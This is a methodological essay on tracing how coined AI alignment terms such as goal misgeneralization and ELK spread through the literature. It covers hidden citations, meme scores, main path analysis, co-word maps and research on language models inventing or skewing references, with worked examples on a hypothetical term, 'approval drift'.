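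In the 127 topics that Meng and colleagues could follow from the start, the chance of citing a foundational paper fell by about 20 percent over 20 years. In three of the four example topics, around 60 percent of the papers with hidden citations cited something that itself cited a foundational paper. When Meng and colleagues included these indirect citations, the chance of citing a foundational paper directly or indirectly rose over time. This rise is partly automatic, because each year adds more papers that cite the foundational ones and that later papers can cite.

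Hidden citations occur for research resources as well as ideas. *Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (2024) looked for articles that named a biobank, a store of biological samples for research, without citing the article that describes it. It found that they made up 77 percent of the articles using the GTEx Project but 14.5 percent of those using the Guangzhou Biobank. Since the rate varies this much among biobanks, there is little reason to expect a standard rate for alignment terms.

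The physics study can't show how often alignment terms go uncited either. Its preprints end on 31 January 2019, before anyone had introduced mesa-optimization, ELK or goal misgeneralization, though they cover the first two and a half years after Amodei and colleagues' paper on reward hacking. Meng and colleagues also analysed computer science and found hidden citations even for fairly new topics such as deep reinforcement learning, so alignment terms probably have them too, but the analyst has to measure how often.

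### Adapting the method to a coinage

The automatic search for catchphrases would miss many alignment terms. It drops single words, which excludes "corrigibility" and "wireheading". Rare terms are also less likely to pass the threshold, because Meng and colleagues require the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval to exceed 0.95. A phrase needs about 50 occurrences to pass, even if they all belong to the same topic. Every foundational paper they found also had a record in Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalogue of publications, but a founding document in Google Docs may not have one.

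Fortunately, the analyst already has the names and the founding document, and needs only the final step, comparing mentions with citations. For rare terms, Meng and colleagues' formula for the chance of citing is safer than a simple ratio:

p(cite | mention) = (papers that do both + ½) / (papers that mention the term + 1)

If three papers mention a term and all three cite the document, the simple ratio is 1, which suggests that everyone gives credit. The formula gives 3.5/4, or 0.875. For the 200 papers on approval drift, both methods give 0.60.

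It is also worth checking whether the term still points to the founding document. Meng and colleagues measure this with a form of entropy, which is low when citations beside a term concentrate on a few papers:

S(d | w) = −Σ P(d | w) ln P(d | w)

Here P(d | w) is the share of citations beside the term w that go to the document d. If 70 percent of the citations beside "approval drift" go to the original post, 20 percent to one later paper and 10 percent to another, the entropy is 0.80, equivalent to about 2.2 equally cited papers (e^0.80). "Quantum discord" scored 4.07, equivalent to about 59 equally cited papers, and "quantum mechanics" scored 6.73, equivalent to about 840. A rising score for a coined term suggests that authors are citing later papers instead of the original document, or using the term for more than one idea.

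The comparison with physics is also limited because alignment researchers often name a problem in the title of the document that introduces it. For 78.8 percent of foundational physics papers, the catchphrase did not appear in the title or abstract, which suggests that other people named the idea later. Naming the problem in the title could make the source easier to remember and cite, but nobody seems to have tested this.

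### Citation errors, noise and bias

Even an explicit citation may point to the wrong work. Bornmann and Leibel collect estimates of how often citations are wrong, either because the cited work doesn't support the claim or because the reference contains a mistake. Most estimates fall between 10 and 20 percent, but they range from 5 to 40 percent, partly because studies define errors differently.

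Bornmann and Leibel call a citation accurate if the citing author used the work. They divide inaccuracy into *citation noise*, which is unwanted random variation in what authors cite, and *citation bias*, which is a systematic preference for certain works. Suppose two founding documents should each receive 100 citations. If each loses 15 to other papers at random, both end up with 85, and the comparison is still fair. But if 15 citations that belong to the first go to the second because it is better known, the totals are 85 and 115, and collecting more papers won't correct the difference.

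Credit for ELK looks vulnerable to bias because the founding document is a web report that indexes handle badly, and at least two later papers on the subject are much easier to find. Popular papers may also attract more citations because they are popular. Tahamtan and Bornmann describe a comparison of 67,578 pairs of healthcare studies. On average, the study an author cited already had about three times as many citations as the one the author passed over. This doesn't prove that popularity caused the choice, since better studies may attract more citations.

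### How language models change citing

Many researchers now use language models to write and to search for literature, which adds two problems. The models sometimes invent references, and they may steer authors towards certain real ones.

In the largest audit of invented references, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex records, then looked up those they didn't find in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a check, so they used the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline and counted any excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a social science preprint archive. They estimate that the four archives gained 146,932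 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

At these rates, about 39 of 10,000 arXiv references would be invented, while 1,000 to 2,000 would contain ordinary errors if the usual estimates apply. The baseline method also needs care with alignment papers. If authors cite more forum posts than they used to, the failure rate may rise because the indexes lack those posts, even though the posts are real.

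The problem has grown quickly in fields close to alignment. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the share of affected papers at these conferences rose from 0.28 percent to 2.59 percent in a year. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. One invented reference it describes gives a real paper's title and venue but entirely wrong authors.

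A check of titles alone, like Zhao and colleagues', would accept that reference. Loose matching helps to recover badly written references to a web report, but it can also count an invented reference as a citation of the founding document. The analyst should therefore check by hand any references that match only loosely, especially in papers from 2023 onwards.

The effect on real references is less clear. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from their 1,746 papers and asked six language models to fill the gaps. They gave each model the paper's title, venue and year, the section heading, the neighbouring sentences and the number of works to cite. The works the models chose generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had chosen, although this gap shrank or reversed for contrasting citations. When the models wrote contrasting citations, they cited works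 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones the human authors had cited. The models would tend to leave out recent criticism of a coined term.

The six models also wrote fewer contrasting citations than the authors did, between 10.7 and 17.2 percent compared with 19 percent. Giving one model, GPT-5.1, web search made little difference to its rate. However, newer models are now available, and filling an isolated gap is quite different from helping an author who knows the literature.

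Different models may also prefer the same papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave eleven models random panels of 30 papers from a set of 120 and asked them to choose up to ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the authors and years were false. The models shared strong preferences for particular papers, while eight human experts given the same panels showed no comparable agreement. If many authors rely on such models, a hundred citations to one document may represent far fewer than a hundred independent decisions.

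Data on real authors suggest the opposite. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 101.6 million citations and compared authors before and after they appeared to start using language models, with non-users as a control group. After they appeared to start, authors cited works that were on average 0.38 years newer and had slightly fewer citations. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that the models caused this. They inferred use from the wording of abstracts, and their data end in June 2024, before more advanced research tools appeared. They also excluded core AI fields from at least their main analysis, so the result may not apply to alignment research.

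Both findings could be right if authors differ in how they use the tools. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, even the real references were skewed towards more prominent researchers. This suggests that authors who don't check a model's references reproduce its bias. More careful authors may use the same tools to find work they would otherwise have missed.

An analyst usually can't tell which authors had a model write their citations, but can at least code citations from before and after the end of 2022 separately. Suppose that 19 percent of citations to a document were contrasting before then, and that models now write half of all citations, with 13 percent of that half contrasting. The overall share would fall to 16 percent, and the concept would appear to have won over some critics even if none had changed their minds.

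## Testing whether a term passes along citations

A term and the citations to its founding document can both become more common without any connection between them. The *meme score* combines the two kinds of evidence by comparing how often a term appears in papers that cite an earlier paper that uses the term with how often it appears in papers that don't. *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes* (Kuhn, Perc and Helbing, 2014) introduced the score and defines a scientific meme as a word or phrase that papers repeat from the papers they cite. The word "meme" comes from Richard Dawkins, who coined it for pieces of culture that people copy from each other, much as organisms copy genes.

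### How the score works

Call a paper a carrier if it contains the term. Kuhn and colleagues searched titles and abstracts, but the calculation also works on full text without the reference lists. It has four parts:

sticking factor = carriers that cite another carrier / all papers that cite a carrier

sparking factor = carriers that cite no other carrier / all papers that cite no carrier

propagation score = sticking factor / sparking factor

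meme score = normalised frequency × propagation score

A term that later authors don't use has a low sticking factor, even if they often cite the paper that coined it. Dividing by the sparking factor filters out ordinary vocabulary. The word "method", for example, is about as common in papers that cite a paper containing it as in papers that don't, so its propagation score is close to 1. Multiplying by frequency lowers the score of phrases that few papers use.

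Suppose 40 papers in a corpus of 10,000 use the term "approval drift". Of the 200 papers that cite a paper using the term, 24 use it themselves, compared with 16 of the 9,800 that don't cite one.

sticking factor = 24 / 200 = 0.12

sparking factor = 16 / 9,800 ≈ 0.0016

propagation score ≈ 73.5

meme score = 0.004 × 73.5 ≈ 0.29

A paper that cites a carrier is about 73 times as likely to use the term as one that doesn't, but 88 percent of papers that cite a carrier don't use the term. The propagation score is high mainly because the term is rare in papers that don't cite a carrier.

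Very rare phrases can get high scores by luck. If only two papers in the corpus contain some odd phrase, and one of them happens to be the only paper that cites the other, the sticking factor is 1/1 and the sparking factor is 1/9,999. The meme score is then 2.0, about seven times that of approval drift. Kuhn and colleagues correct for this with a small number, δ:

propagation score = [a / (b + δ)] / [(c + δ) / (d + δ)]

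Here a/b is the original sticking factor and c/d the original sparking factor. The correction has the same effect as adding δ imaginary papers that contain every term and cite nothing, and another δ that contain no terms and cite everything. With δ = 3, the value Kuhn and colleagues normally used, the odd phrase's score drops from 2.0 to about 0.13, but approval drift's only from 0.29 to 0.24. The correction also avoids division by zero when every paper containing the term cites another that does.

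Another adjustment deals with short terms that occur inside longer ones. In physics, "littlest" gets nearly the same propagation score as "the littlest Higgs model" because it rarely occurs anywhere else. Kuhn and colleagues therefore don't count a paper towards the short term's sticking if the paper and the works it cites use the term only within the same longer phrase. "Misgeneralization" would need the same treatment because it often appears in "goal misgeneralization".

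### When the source is missing from the data

Now suppose that 10 of the 16 papers that seemed to use "approval drift" independently had in fact cited a forum post containing the term. The index has no record of the post, so the calculation treats them as if they had come up with the phrase themselves. If no other paper cited the post, adding its citations gives

sticking factor = 34 / 210 ≈ 0.162

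sparking factor = 6 / 9,790 ≈ 0.0006

propagation score ≈ 264

The score more than triples even though the papers are the same. If another 90 papers had cited the post without using the term, the sticking factor would be 34/300 and the propagation score about 183. The score also depends on whether the post itself counts as a document in the corpus. Without the 90 extra papers, counting the post adds one more carrier that cites no other carrier, which lowers the score from 264 to about 226. The analyst should choose one rule and apply it to every term.

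Missing references make terms coined in informal publications look less dependent on citations than they are. An analyst would need to recover those references before fairly comparing "mesa-optimization", which came from a preprint, with ELK, which came from a Google document. Hidden citations can have a similar effect, because the test counts many of them as independent uses.

Exact matching also misses inheritance when a paper renames an idea, for example by citing work on "reward gaming" but calling the problem "reward hacking". Kuhn and colleagues suggest that chemical formulas score highly on their measure partly because they have a standard form, with few synonyms or spelling variants. Alignment terms have many of both, so it is better to calculate one score for all of an idea's names together, then a score for each name to see which ones people copied.

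### Tests on physics papers

Kuhn and colleagues mainly tested the score on almost half a million papers that the American Physical Society published between 1893 and 2009. The phrase "loop quantum cosmology" scored highest. Two doctoral students with physics degrees judged the top 150 phrases, mixed with 300 random ones. They agreed that 81 percent of the top phrases were important physics concepts, compared with 25 percent of phrases picked at random and 19 percent of phrases picked in proportion to their frequency.

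About 70 percent of the top ten phrases in the ranking were on a list of 5,178 terms from the titles of physics articles on Wikipedia, but only 26 percent of the top hundred were. The ranking still matched the list clearly better than rankings by frequency, by change over time or by differences between journals.

Finally, they kept the citation network but shuffled the titles and abstracts among papers published around the same time. The number of phrases with a score above zero fell from about 1.4 million to 89,356, and the high scores disappeared. The original scores therefore can't be due only to the shape of the network and publication order.

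These are good tests of whether the score can pick out concepts from a mass of phrases. They are much less useful to an analyst tracing a coinage, who already knows that it is a concept and wants to know how people came to use it.

### Applying the score to AI research

In *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, Giziński and colleagues scored over 1.7 million phrases from the abstracts of 166,455 AI papers. They kept the 251 phrases that scored above 0.25 and appeared more than 20 times, and judged about 80 percent of them meaningful. The rest included "paper", "results" and "art", which came from "state of the art".

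Words like these get high meme scores because high frequency can make up for weak propagation. A word that appears in 40 percent of papers and has a propagation score of 1 gets a meme score of 0.4, higher than the 0.29 for approval drift. The correction δ wouldn't remove such words, since it mainly affects rare ones. For a term chosen in advance, the propagation score is therefore more informative than the meme score.

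The study also introduced a *conditioned sticking factor*, which measures how often a term sticks when it comes from a particular group of authors:

conditioned sticking factor = papers that use the term and cite a carrier from the group / all papers that cite a carrier from the group

In the study's six-paper example, three papers cite a carrier and one of them repeats the term, so the ordinary sticking factor is 1/3. Two of the three cite a carrier from the chosen group, and one of those two repeats the term, so the conditioned sticking factor is 1/2. Giziński and colleagues did not condition the sparking factor, because the term in a paper that cites no carrier from the group may still have come from a paper in another group.

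They used this measure to compare papers by academics, by companies in general and by 17 "Big Tech" companies, including Google and Nvidia. When they compared all the terms at once, they found no significant difference between the three groups. When they compared the same terms across groups, however, terms from Big Tech papers stuck most often, followed by those from other company papers, and terms from academic papers stuck least often.

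Comparing the same terms is fairer, because the groups write about different things. However, only about 0.5 percent of the papers came purely from Big Tech, and the first comparison left out all factors of zero. If the second did too, it would favour small groups, because the smallest factor above zero is 0.33 for a term with three citing papers and 0.003 for one with 300. Authors may also copy more from Big Tech papers because they build on the software and data released with those papers.

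The data end in 2020, before anyone had introduced ELK or goal misgeneralization. They also omit publications outside the standard indexes, which the study describes as a problem for measuring the influence of developers such as Anthropic.

The same approach works for other properties of the cited work. In *Big Missing Data*, Araújo and Fontainha (2017) calculated separate propagation scores for physics papers with male and female first authors and found almost no difference for 14 of 15 common terms. An alignment analyst could compare forum posts with conference papers. If 30 of the 150 papers that cite a post containing "approval drift" repeat the term, and 12 of the 120 that cite a conference paper containing it do, the factors are 0.20 and 0.10.

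### Main path analysis

The meme score uses only direct citations. *Main path analysis* follows longer chains of citations to find the route that connects the most work in a field. According to *Order in Innovation* (2023), it was first used to trace the research that led to the discovery of the structure of DNA. *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* (Batagelj, 2003) describes a fast version.

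1. Draw an arrow from each paper to every later paper that cites it.
2. Remove any loops, since a chain that returns to its starting point could go round forever.
3. Add an artificial start before all the papers that cite nothing else in the set, and an artificial end after all those that nothing else in the set cites.
4. For each arrow, multiply the number of routes from the start to the cited paper by the number of routes from the citing paper to the end. The result is the number of complete routes that use the arrow.
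5. From the start, follow the arrow with the highest count at each step until you reach the end. An alternative is to choose the complete route whose counts have the highest total.

Suppose post A introduces the term "approval drift". Papers B and C cite A, D cites both B and C, E and F cite D, and G cites only C.

| Arrow | Routes in × routes out | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| A to C | 1 × 3 | 3 |
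| B to D | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| C to D | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| C to G | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| D to E | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| D to F | 2 × 1 | 2 |

The main path runs from A to C to D, and then to either E or F, which tie. Its total is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, while going through B instead of C gives 6.

A path like this can show where a name changed. If C writes "approval drift" and D writes "rater flattery", the analyst knows to read the passage where D cites C. A meme score for the original name would show only that it had not spread. *Bibliometric Patterns and Concept Evolution Trajectories in research publications* (2022) describes a method that combines path analysis with text analysis. The path also differs from a list of highly cited papers. Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff (2009) explain in *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite(TM)-based historiograms* that it favours papers that both build on earlier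 work and remain a source for later work.

A single path can leave out papers that matter just as much as those on it. In the example, B is left out only because G happened to cite C. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, found many routes almost as good as the best one, and recommend keeping every paper on any of the longest chains. Here the longest chains have three arrows, and together they include every paper except G. After testing various methods on artificial networks and more than twenty real ones, they saw no advantage in the traditional main path.

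Nobody can prove that citation paths capture influence, since social and institutional factors matter too. Many case studies report that the paths match the known history of a field, but studies that find a mismatch are less likely to be published.

Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff expect a main path in a field that draws little on other fields, but alignment research draws heavily on machine learning. A path through all the works it cites might run through famous machine-learning papers that have nothing to do with the concept being traced. Limiting the set to papers that use one of the concept's names or cite its founding document avoids this, but leaves out any earlier sources of the idea.

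Loops are also more likely when the corpus merges all versions of a preprint. A revised preprint may cite a newer paper that cited its first version, so each appears to come before the other. Batagelj removes these loops by giving each paper in the loop a separate "preprint" copy and having the papers cite those copies.

### Following the Matthew effect

In *Tracing scientific influence*, Scharnhorst and Garfield (2010) tried to follow a single idea through its citations. In 1968, Robert Merton published a paper on what he called the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists often get more credit than lesser-known ones for the same contribution. Scharnhorst and Garfield found 741 citations to this paper up to June 2009, spread over 368 journals. They sorted the journals into fields by hand and used the program HistCite to chart the citation links in date order.

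Sociologists took up the paper first. Researchers in science and technology studies cited it increasingly from the mid-1970s, and physicists studying networks began to cite it regularly after 2004. But Scharnhorst and Garfield found no clear route from one discipline to the next, and the number of disciplines citing the paper varied too much from year to year to show a trend.

Part of the shift between fields came from the creation of new journals. *Scientometrics*, which published more of the citing papers than any other journal, did not exist until 1978. Similarly, a rise in workshop papers about an alignment term may partly reflect new workshops. A journal's field also did not always match a paper's subject. Two papers in physics journals cited Merton as early as 1969, but one was about information centres and the other about the spread of science to developing countries.

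Scharnhorst and Garfield concluded that only a close reading of the citing papers could show whether people's reasons for citing Merton had changed. They also tracked only citations to his paper, so they missed any work that used his ideas without citing it. If 741 citations over four decades don't show a clear route, a few dozen citations to an alignment post probably won't either without a lot of reading.

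### Other reasons why terms follow citations

A term's propagation score will be high if authors learn the term from the papers they cite. It can also be high for other reasons, probably most often because papers on the same topic cite each other and use the same vocabulary anyway.

The propagation score can depend heavily on the comparison group. Suppose only 400 of the 10,000 papers in the first example are about alignment, including all 40 carriers of "approval drift" and all 200 papers that cite a carrier. Among alignment papers alone, the sticking factor is still 24/200, or 0.12, but the sparking factor rises to 16/200, or 0.08. The propagation score falls from 73.5 to 1.5, and chance could easily explain a difference that small. Most of the original score came from comparing alignment papers with papers on other subjects.

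Kuhn and colleagues' shuffling test doesn't rule out this explanation, because moving titles and abstracts around the network also separated papers on the same topic. A stricter test would shuffle texts only among alignment papers of similar date, and ideally only among those on the same kind of problem.

Shared authors can have a similar effect. A researcher who coins a term will probably keep using it and citing the paper that introduced it, even if no one else adopts it. Araújo and Fontainha found that 22.6 percent of the citations in their physics data were self-citations. If 30 of the 200 papers that cite a carrier of "approval drift" cite only their own authors' work, and 9 of those 30 use the term, leaving out the 30 papers lowers the propagation score from 73.5 to about 54. The analyst should report the score with and without them. Colleagues at the same laboratory are harder to account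 for, because they may learn a term in conversation and routinely cite each other.

Authors also add citations after they have started using a term. Someone may hear "approval drift" at a workshop, use it in a draft and only then look for a paper to cite, or a reviewer may ask for the reference. The finished paper looks the same as one whose author learned the term by reading. Earlier versions of a preprint sometimes show the order, but only if the author added the citation after first posting it. For a small set, such as the 24 papers that both use the term and cite a carrier, it may be simplest to ask the researchers who wrote them, though some will have forgotten where they first came across the term. Their answers would still cover only where they learned it, and finding out whether the name led to new research requires a causal design.

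## Mapping the words that appear with a term

An analyst can draw a *co-word map*, a network of terms linked by how often they occur in the same texts. The map shows which problems and methods are discussed along with a term, while citations show only which papers an author acknowledged. Maps from successive periods show whether those topics have changed.

### Choosing and merging terms

Many of these maps come from VOSviewer, a free program from Leiden University. *Text mining and visualization using VOSviewer* (van Eck and Waltman, 2011) explains that the program labels each word's part of speech and keeps any sequence of nouns and adjectives that ends with a noun, such as "text mining" but not "degrees of freedom".

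"Goal misgeneralization" should get through this filter, but "eliciting latent knowledge" may not, because "eliciting" is a verb form. The map might then contain only "latent knowledge", a phrase that other fields also use. The abbreviation wouldn't help, because VOSviewer can't connect abbreviations to full terms, according to Gorlaeus Library's tutorial on the program, *3.2 Creating an overview of topics*.

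The program then gives each phrase a relevance score. A general phrase such as "new method" occurs with other phrases in roughly the same proportions as in the corpus as a whole, while a specialised phrase occurs mostly with a few others. The further a phrase departs from the overall pattern, the higher its score. *Exploring the relationship between the Engineering and Physical Sciences and the Health* (2014) calls removing general phrases crucial, because they distort the structure of the map. *A large-scale bibliometric analysis of global climate change research* (2021) kept the most relevant 60 percent of phrases, a cut-off that it says typically works reasonably well.

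This is sensible for mapping a field but risky for tracing a new term. If authors in many areas start to mention goal misgeneralization, the words that appear with it become more varied and its score could fall. The program might then drop the term because it had spread.

A thesaurus file, a two-column list of terms to merge or leave out, solves some of these problems. *Using Data Mining to Explore Calmodulin Bibliography* (2019), a study of research on a calcium-binding protein, used one to group synonyms and remove general terms, and kept 200 terms. An analyst tracing a coined term can fill in the file from the list of names made at the start. A second map that keeps the names separate is also useful, because "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" may appear with quite different words.

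### Counting joint occurrences

Binary counting, which counts a term at most once per text, usually works best here, but the text doesn't have to be a whole paper. Two terms twenty pages apart may be unrelated, so an analyst with full text can treat each paragraph as a separate document. Van Eck and Waltman did this with a doctoral thesis, and the resulting clusters matched its chapters reasonably well.

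Raw joint counts favour common words, so the next step is to normalise them. Suppose that in a corpus of 5,000 papers, "approval drift" occurs in 20, "rater disagreement" in 100, and both in 10. Two common measures are

equivalence index = (papers with both)² / (papers with the first × papers with the second)

association strength = papers with both / (papers with the first × papers with the second)

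The equivalence index comes from the sociologist Michel Callon and his colleagues. It multiplies the share of the first term's papers that contain the second by the share of the second term's papers that contain the first. If the first term appears in 20 papers, the second in 100, and both in 10, the index is 10/20 × 10/100 = 0.05. Two terms that always occur together score 1.

VOSviewer uses the association strength, which here is 10/(20 × 100) = 0.005. This number is hard to interpret alone, but multiplying it by the 5,000 papers in the corpus gives 25, the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences. If the two terms were unrelated, they would appear together in about 20 × 100/5,000 = 0.4 papers by chance, and they actually appear together in 10. *A Comparison of Two Techniques for Bibliometric Mapping* (van Eck, Waltman and colleagues, 2010) recommends the association strength and notes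 that it is proportional to this ratio.

Their formula divides by each term's total number of joint occurrences with all other terms. *Global Scientific Research Landscape on Medical Informatics From 2011 to 2020* instead describes the program as dividing by each term's own occurrences, as in the example. A value from the software may therefore differ from one calculated by hand.

The choice of measure can change which neighbour looks most important. This table compares three invented neighbours of "approval drift".

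| Neighbour | Papers with it | Papers with both | Expected by chance | Ratio to chance | Equivalence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "model" | 2,500 | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.0045 |
| "rater disagreement" | 100 | 10 | 0.4 | 25 | 0.05 |
| "rater fatigue" | 5 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.01 |

"Model" ranks first by raw count, "rater disagreement" by the equivalence index, and "rater fatigue" by the ratio, based on a single paper. For a rare new term, the equivalence index is probably the safer measure. An analyst who prefers the ratio should at least require several papers that contain both terms.

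A third option is the Ochiai coefficient. When calculated from these counts, it is the square root of the equivalence index (about 0.22 for "rater disagreement"), so it ranks neighbours in the same order. Zhou and Leydesdorff (2015), in *The Normalization of Occurrence and Co-occurrence Matrices in Bibliometrics*, recommend it for tables of joint counts. They object to using the cosine or the Pearson correlation on such tables because this normalises the data twice and overstates similarity. Van Eck and colleagues also object to the Pearson correlation, but not to the cosine.

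These measures are all unstable when the counts are small. If 7 papers instead of 10 contained both "approval drift" and "rater disagreement", the ratio would fall from 25 to 17.5 and the equivalence index from 0.05 to about 0.025. Three papers could easily go missing because one team changed its wording or a program failed to read some PDFs. If every count were ten times larger, losing three papers would only lower the ratio from 25 to 24.25.

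Even 17.5 is far above chance, so the link between the terms is probably real, but its strength relative to other links is uncertain. The ten papers could also all come from one laboratory, so the analyst should count research teams as well as papers.

### Laying out and grouping the terms

VOSviewer places the terms so as to minimise

Σ (association strength of a pair × squared distance between them)

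while keeping the average distance between terms at 1. Without that condition, the best solution would be to put every term in the same spot. The result is that each term tends to end up near the average position of the others, weighted by how strongly it is linked to them. A coinage with equally strong links to two distant topics will land somewhere between them, perhaps next to a third topic that it never occurs with. The analyst should therefore check any interesting neighbour against the actual counts.

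The axes of these maps have no meaning, as *The Arabic Citation Index* (2021) notes of its own map. Circle size in that map shows how many records mention the term, but in *AI Safety for Everyone* it shows the relevance score, so a large circle doesn't always mean a common term.

Joint counts also can't show who influenced whom. If ten papers mention both approval drift and rater disagreement, people studying rater disagreement may have taken up the new concept of approval drift, or its inventors may have borrowed from them. Both groups may also have been responding to something else.

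A clustering algorithm then divides the terms into clusters, with stronger links within clusters than between them. The number of clusters is partly a matter of choice, as it was for Kirchner and colleagues, because it depends on the settings. The calmodulin study got four clusters with a resolution of 1 and a minimum cluster size of 10. Raising the resolution generally produces more and smaller clusters. With a minimum size of 10, five closely linked terms about mesa-optimization could not form their own cluster. It therefore helps to try several settings and see whether the coined term keeps the same neighbours.

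Callon's approach describes each cluster with two numbers:

density = 100 × (sum of equivalence indices between terms inside the cluster) / (number of terms in the cluster)

centrality = 10 × (sum of equivalence indices between terms inside the cluster and terms outside it)

Density measures how strongly the terms in a cluster are linked to each other, and centrality measures how strongly the cluster is linked to the rest of the field. If a cluster has three terms, with equivalence indices of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 between them, its density is 100 × 0.12/3 = 4. If their links to terms outside the cluster add up to 0.02, its centrality is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

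*Human-Centered AI and Autonomy in Robotics* (Casini, Ducange and colleagues, 2025) plots clusters by density and centrality using SciMAT. Clusters that score high on both are well developed and central to the field. Those with high density but low centrality are specialised and isolated, and a concept that only a few forum writers discuss would probably appear among them.

Their labels for the other two combinations seem to be swapped. They describe clusters with high centrality and low density as "emerging or declining" and clusters low on both as "basic", which is the reverse of the usual scheme. The centrality and density values are therefore a better guide than the label to whether a coinage is emerging.

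### Three studies and what they could have found

*AI Safety for Everyone* is based on a search of Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023. The search combined terms for AI and machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666 papers. Two reviewers added 117 more by snowball sampling from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after reading titles, abstracts and then full texts.

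The reviewers' map of titles and abstracts has four clusters. The largest covers people and society, including trust and accountability, and the others cover safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. The reviewers see these clusters as strong reason to treat AI safety as a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. They may be right, but the search terms probably helped produce the clusters. "Robust" is a standard word in research on classifying noisy data, so a search for it will bring in work on supervised learning. Screening limited this effect by removing papers that didn't give a clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation.

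The map is a poor place to look for newly coined terms. To be included, a term had to occur in at least 10 of the 383 papers (2.6 percent) and have a high enough relevance score. The review discusses mesa-optimization and corrigibility in its text but mentions neither when it describes the clusters. Even a term that met both criteria might not be visible, because the figure omits some labels. The reviewers acknowledge that they also left out forums and most preprints.

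*Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) maps the keywords that occur at least five times in 608 Scopus records with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. A paper on goal misgeneralization would be missing if its record used neither phrase. Links to "AI safety" on this map are also hard to interpret, because the search selected papers for using one of these phrases.

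Azmi and colleagues say they standardised keyword synonyms, but their table of the most common keywords lists "Reinforcement Learning" 66 times and "Reinforcement Learnings" 38 times. The number of papers with either keyword could be from 66 to 104, depending on how many have both. The table also includes "Article", which an author is unlikely to choose, so some of the keywords probably came from the database. Database staff tend to use an established vocabulary, so a new term could be missing from a keyword map for years.

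For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska began with 34,135 English abstracts in the ACL Anthology, published from 2022 to August 2025. They kept the 1,089 papers that matched at least two of seven keywords: "align", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforc", "prefer" and "sociotech". "Align" alone occurs in 3,344 abstracts, so the rule removed at least two thirds of those. Requiring a second keyword is sensible because "align" has another meaning in language processing, but it makes the search more likely to capture some coined terms than others. An abstract about reward hacking may well mention both reinforcement learning and feedback, while one about eliciting latent knowledge may contain none of the keywords.

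Dönmez and Falenska next grouped the papers by topic and dropped ten groups that they considered unrelated to alignment. One of these covered agents and sequential decisions, where papers on goal misgeneralization would probably fall. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and judged that 497 were about alignment, so 37 percent of the papers the automatic filters had kept were irrelevant. The annotators' agreement, measured by average Cohen's kappa, was 0.55 on the first 50 papers and 0.80 on the next 50, after they had discussed their disagreements.

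The study kept the 281 papers that dealt with social questions and only with text. It then sorted them into ten topics by finding groups of words that tend to occur together. It used only single words and two-word phrases, so a three-word term like "eliciting latent knowledge" could appear only in pieces.

| | Papers in the final corpus | Minimum for a term | As a share of the corpus | Papers with a term used by 1 percent |
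|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | 383 | 10 | 2.6% | 4 |
| Azmi and colleagues | 608 | 5 | 0.8% | 6 |
| *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* | 281 | 2 | 0.7% | 3 |

A term that 1 percent of the papers use would fail the first study's minimum and pass the other two. Passing doesn't guarantee that the term will be visible, because three papers are unlikely to influence the name of a topic that contains thirty. An analyst tracing a new term does better to keep it on the map however rare it is, or to skip the map and publish a table of the words that appear with it and how often each one does.

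### Comparing periods

Casini and colleagues divided 2,564 robotics papers into three periods, clustered the keywords in each, and drew lines between clusters that shared keywords. The thickness of a line shows the *inclusion index*, the number of shared keywords divided by the number in the smaller cluster. If "approval drift" belongs to a cluster of four keywords in one period and a cluster of six in the next, and the clusters share two, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. It would then make sense to read the papers that contain the four new keywords.

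A term can seem to emerge in a later period only because that period has more papers. For example, a term used in 0.5 percent of papers appears in 5 out of 1,000 and 50 out of 10,000. If the maps include only terms found in at least ten papers, the term will be missing from the first period and present in the second. The simplest solution is to draw random samples of equal size from each period and make the maps several times. But if only twenty papers use a term, a small sample may contain just one or two of them, so it is better to use all the papers and directly compare the words that appear with the term in each period.

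### Detecting a change in meaning

The words that appear near a term may change because people have applied the same concept to new topics, or because the term now means something else. *Word embeddings* help to detect changes in meaning. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers derived from the words around it, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists.

Suppose an analyst takes ten passages from each of two years, all containing "scheming", a word whose meaning has shifted. For each year, the analyst counts how many passages have each of four other words near "scheming".

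| Year | "training" | "goal" | "prompt" | "tool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The cosine similarity of the two rows is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the rows' lengths:

(8×3 + 6×4 + 1×7 + 0×6) / (√101 × √110) ≈ 0.52

A value of 1 would mean that the neighbours occurred in the same proportions, and 0 that the rows had no neighbours in common.

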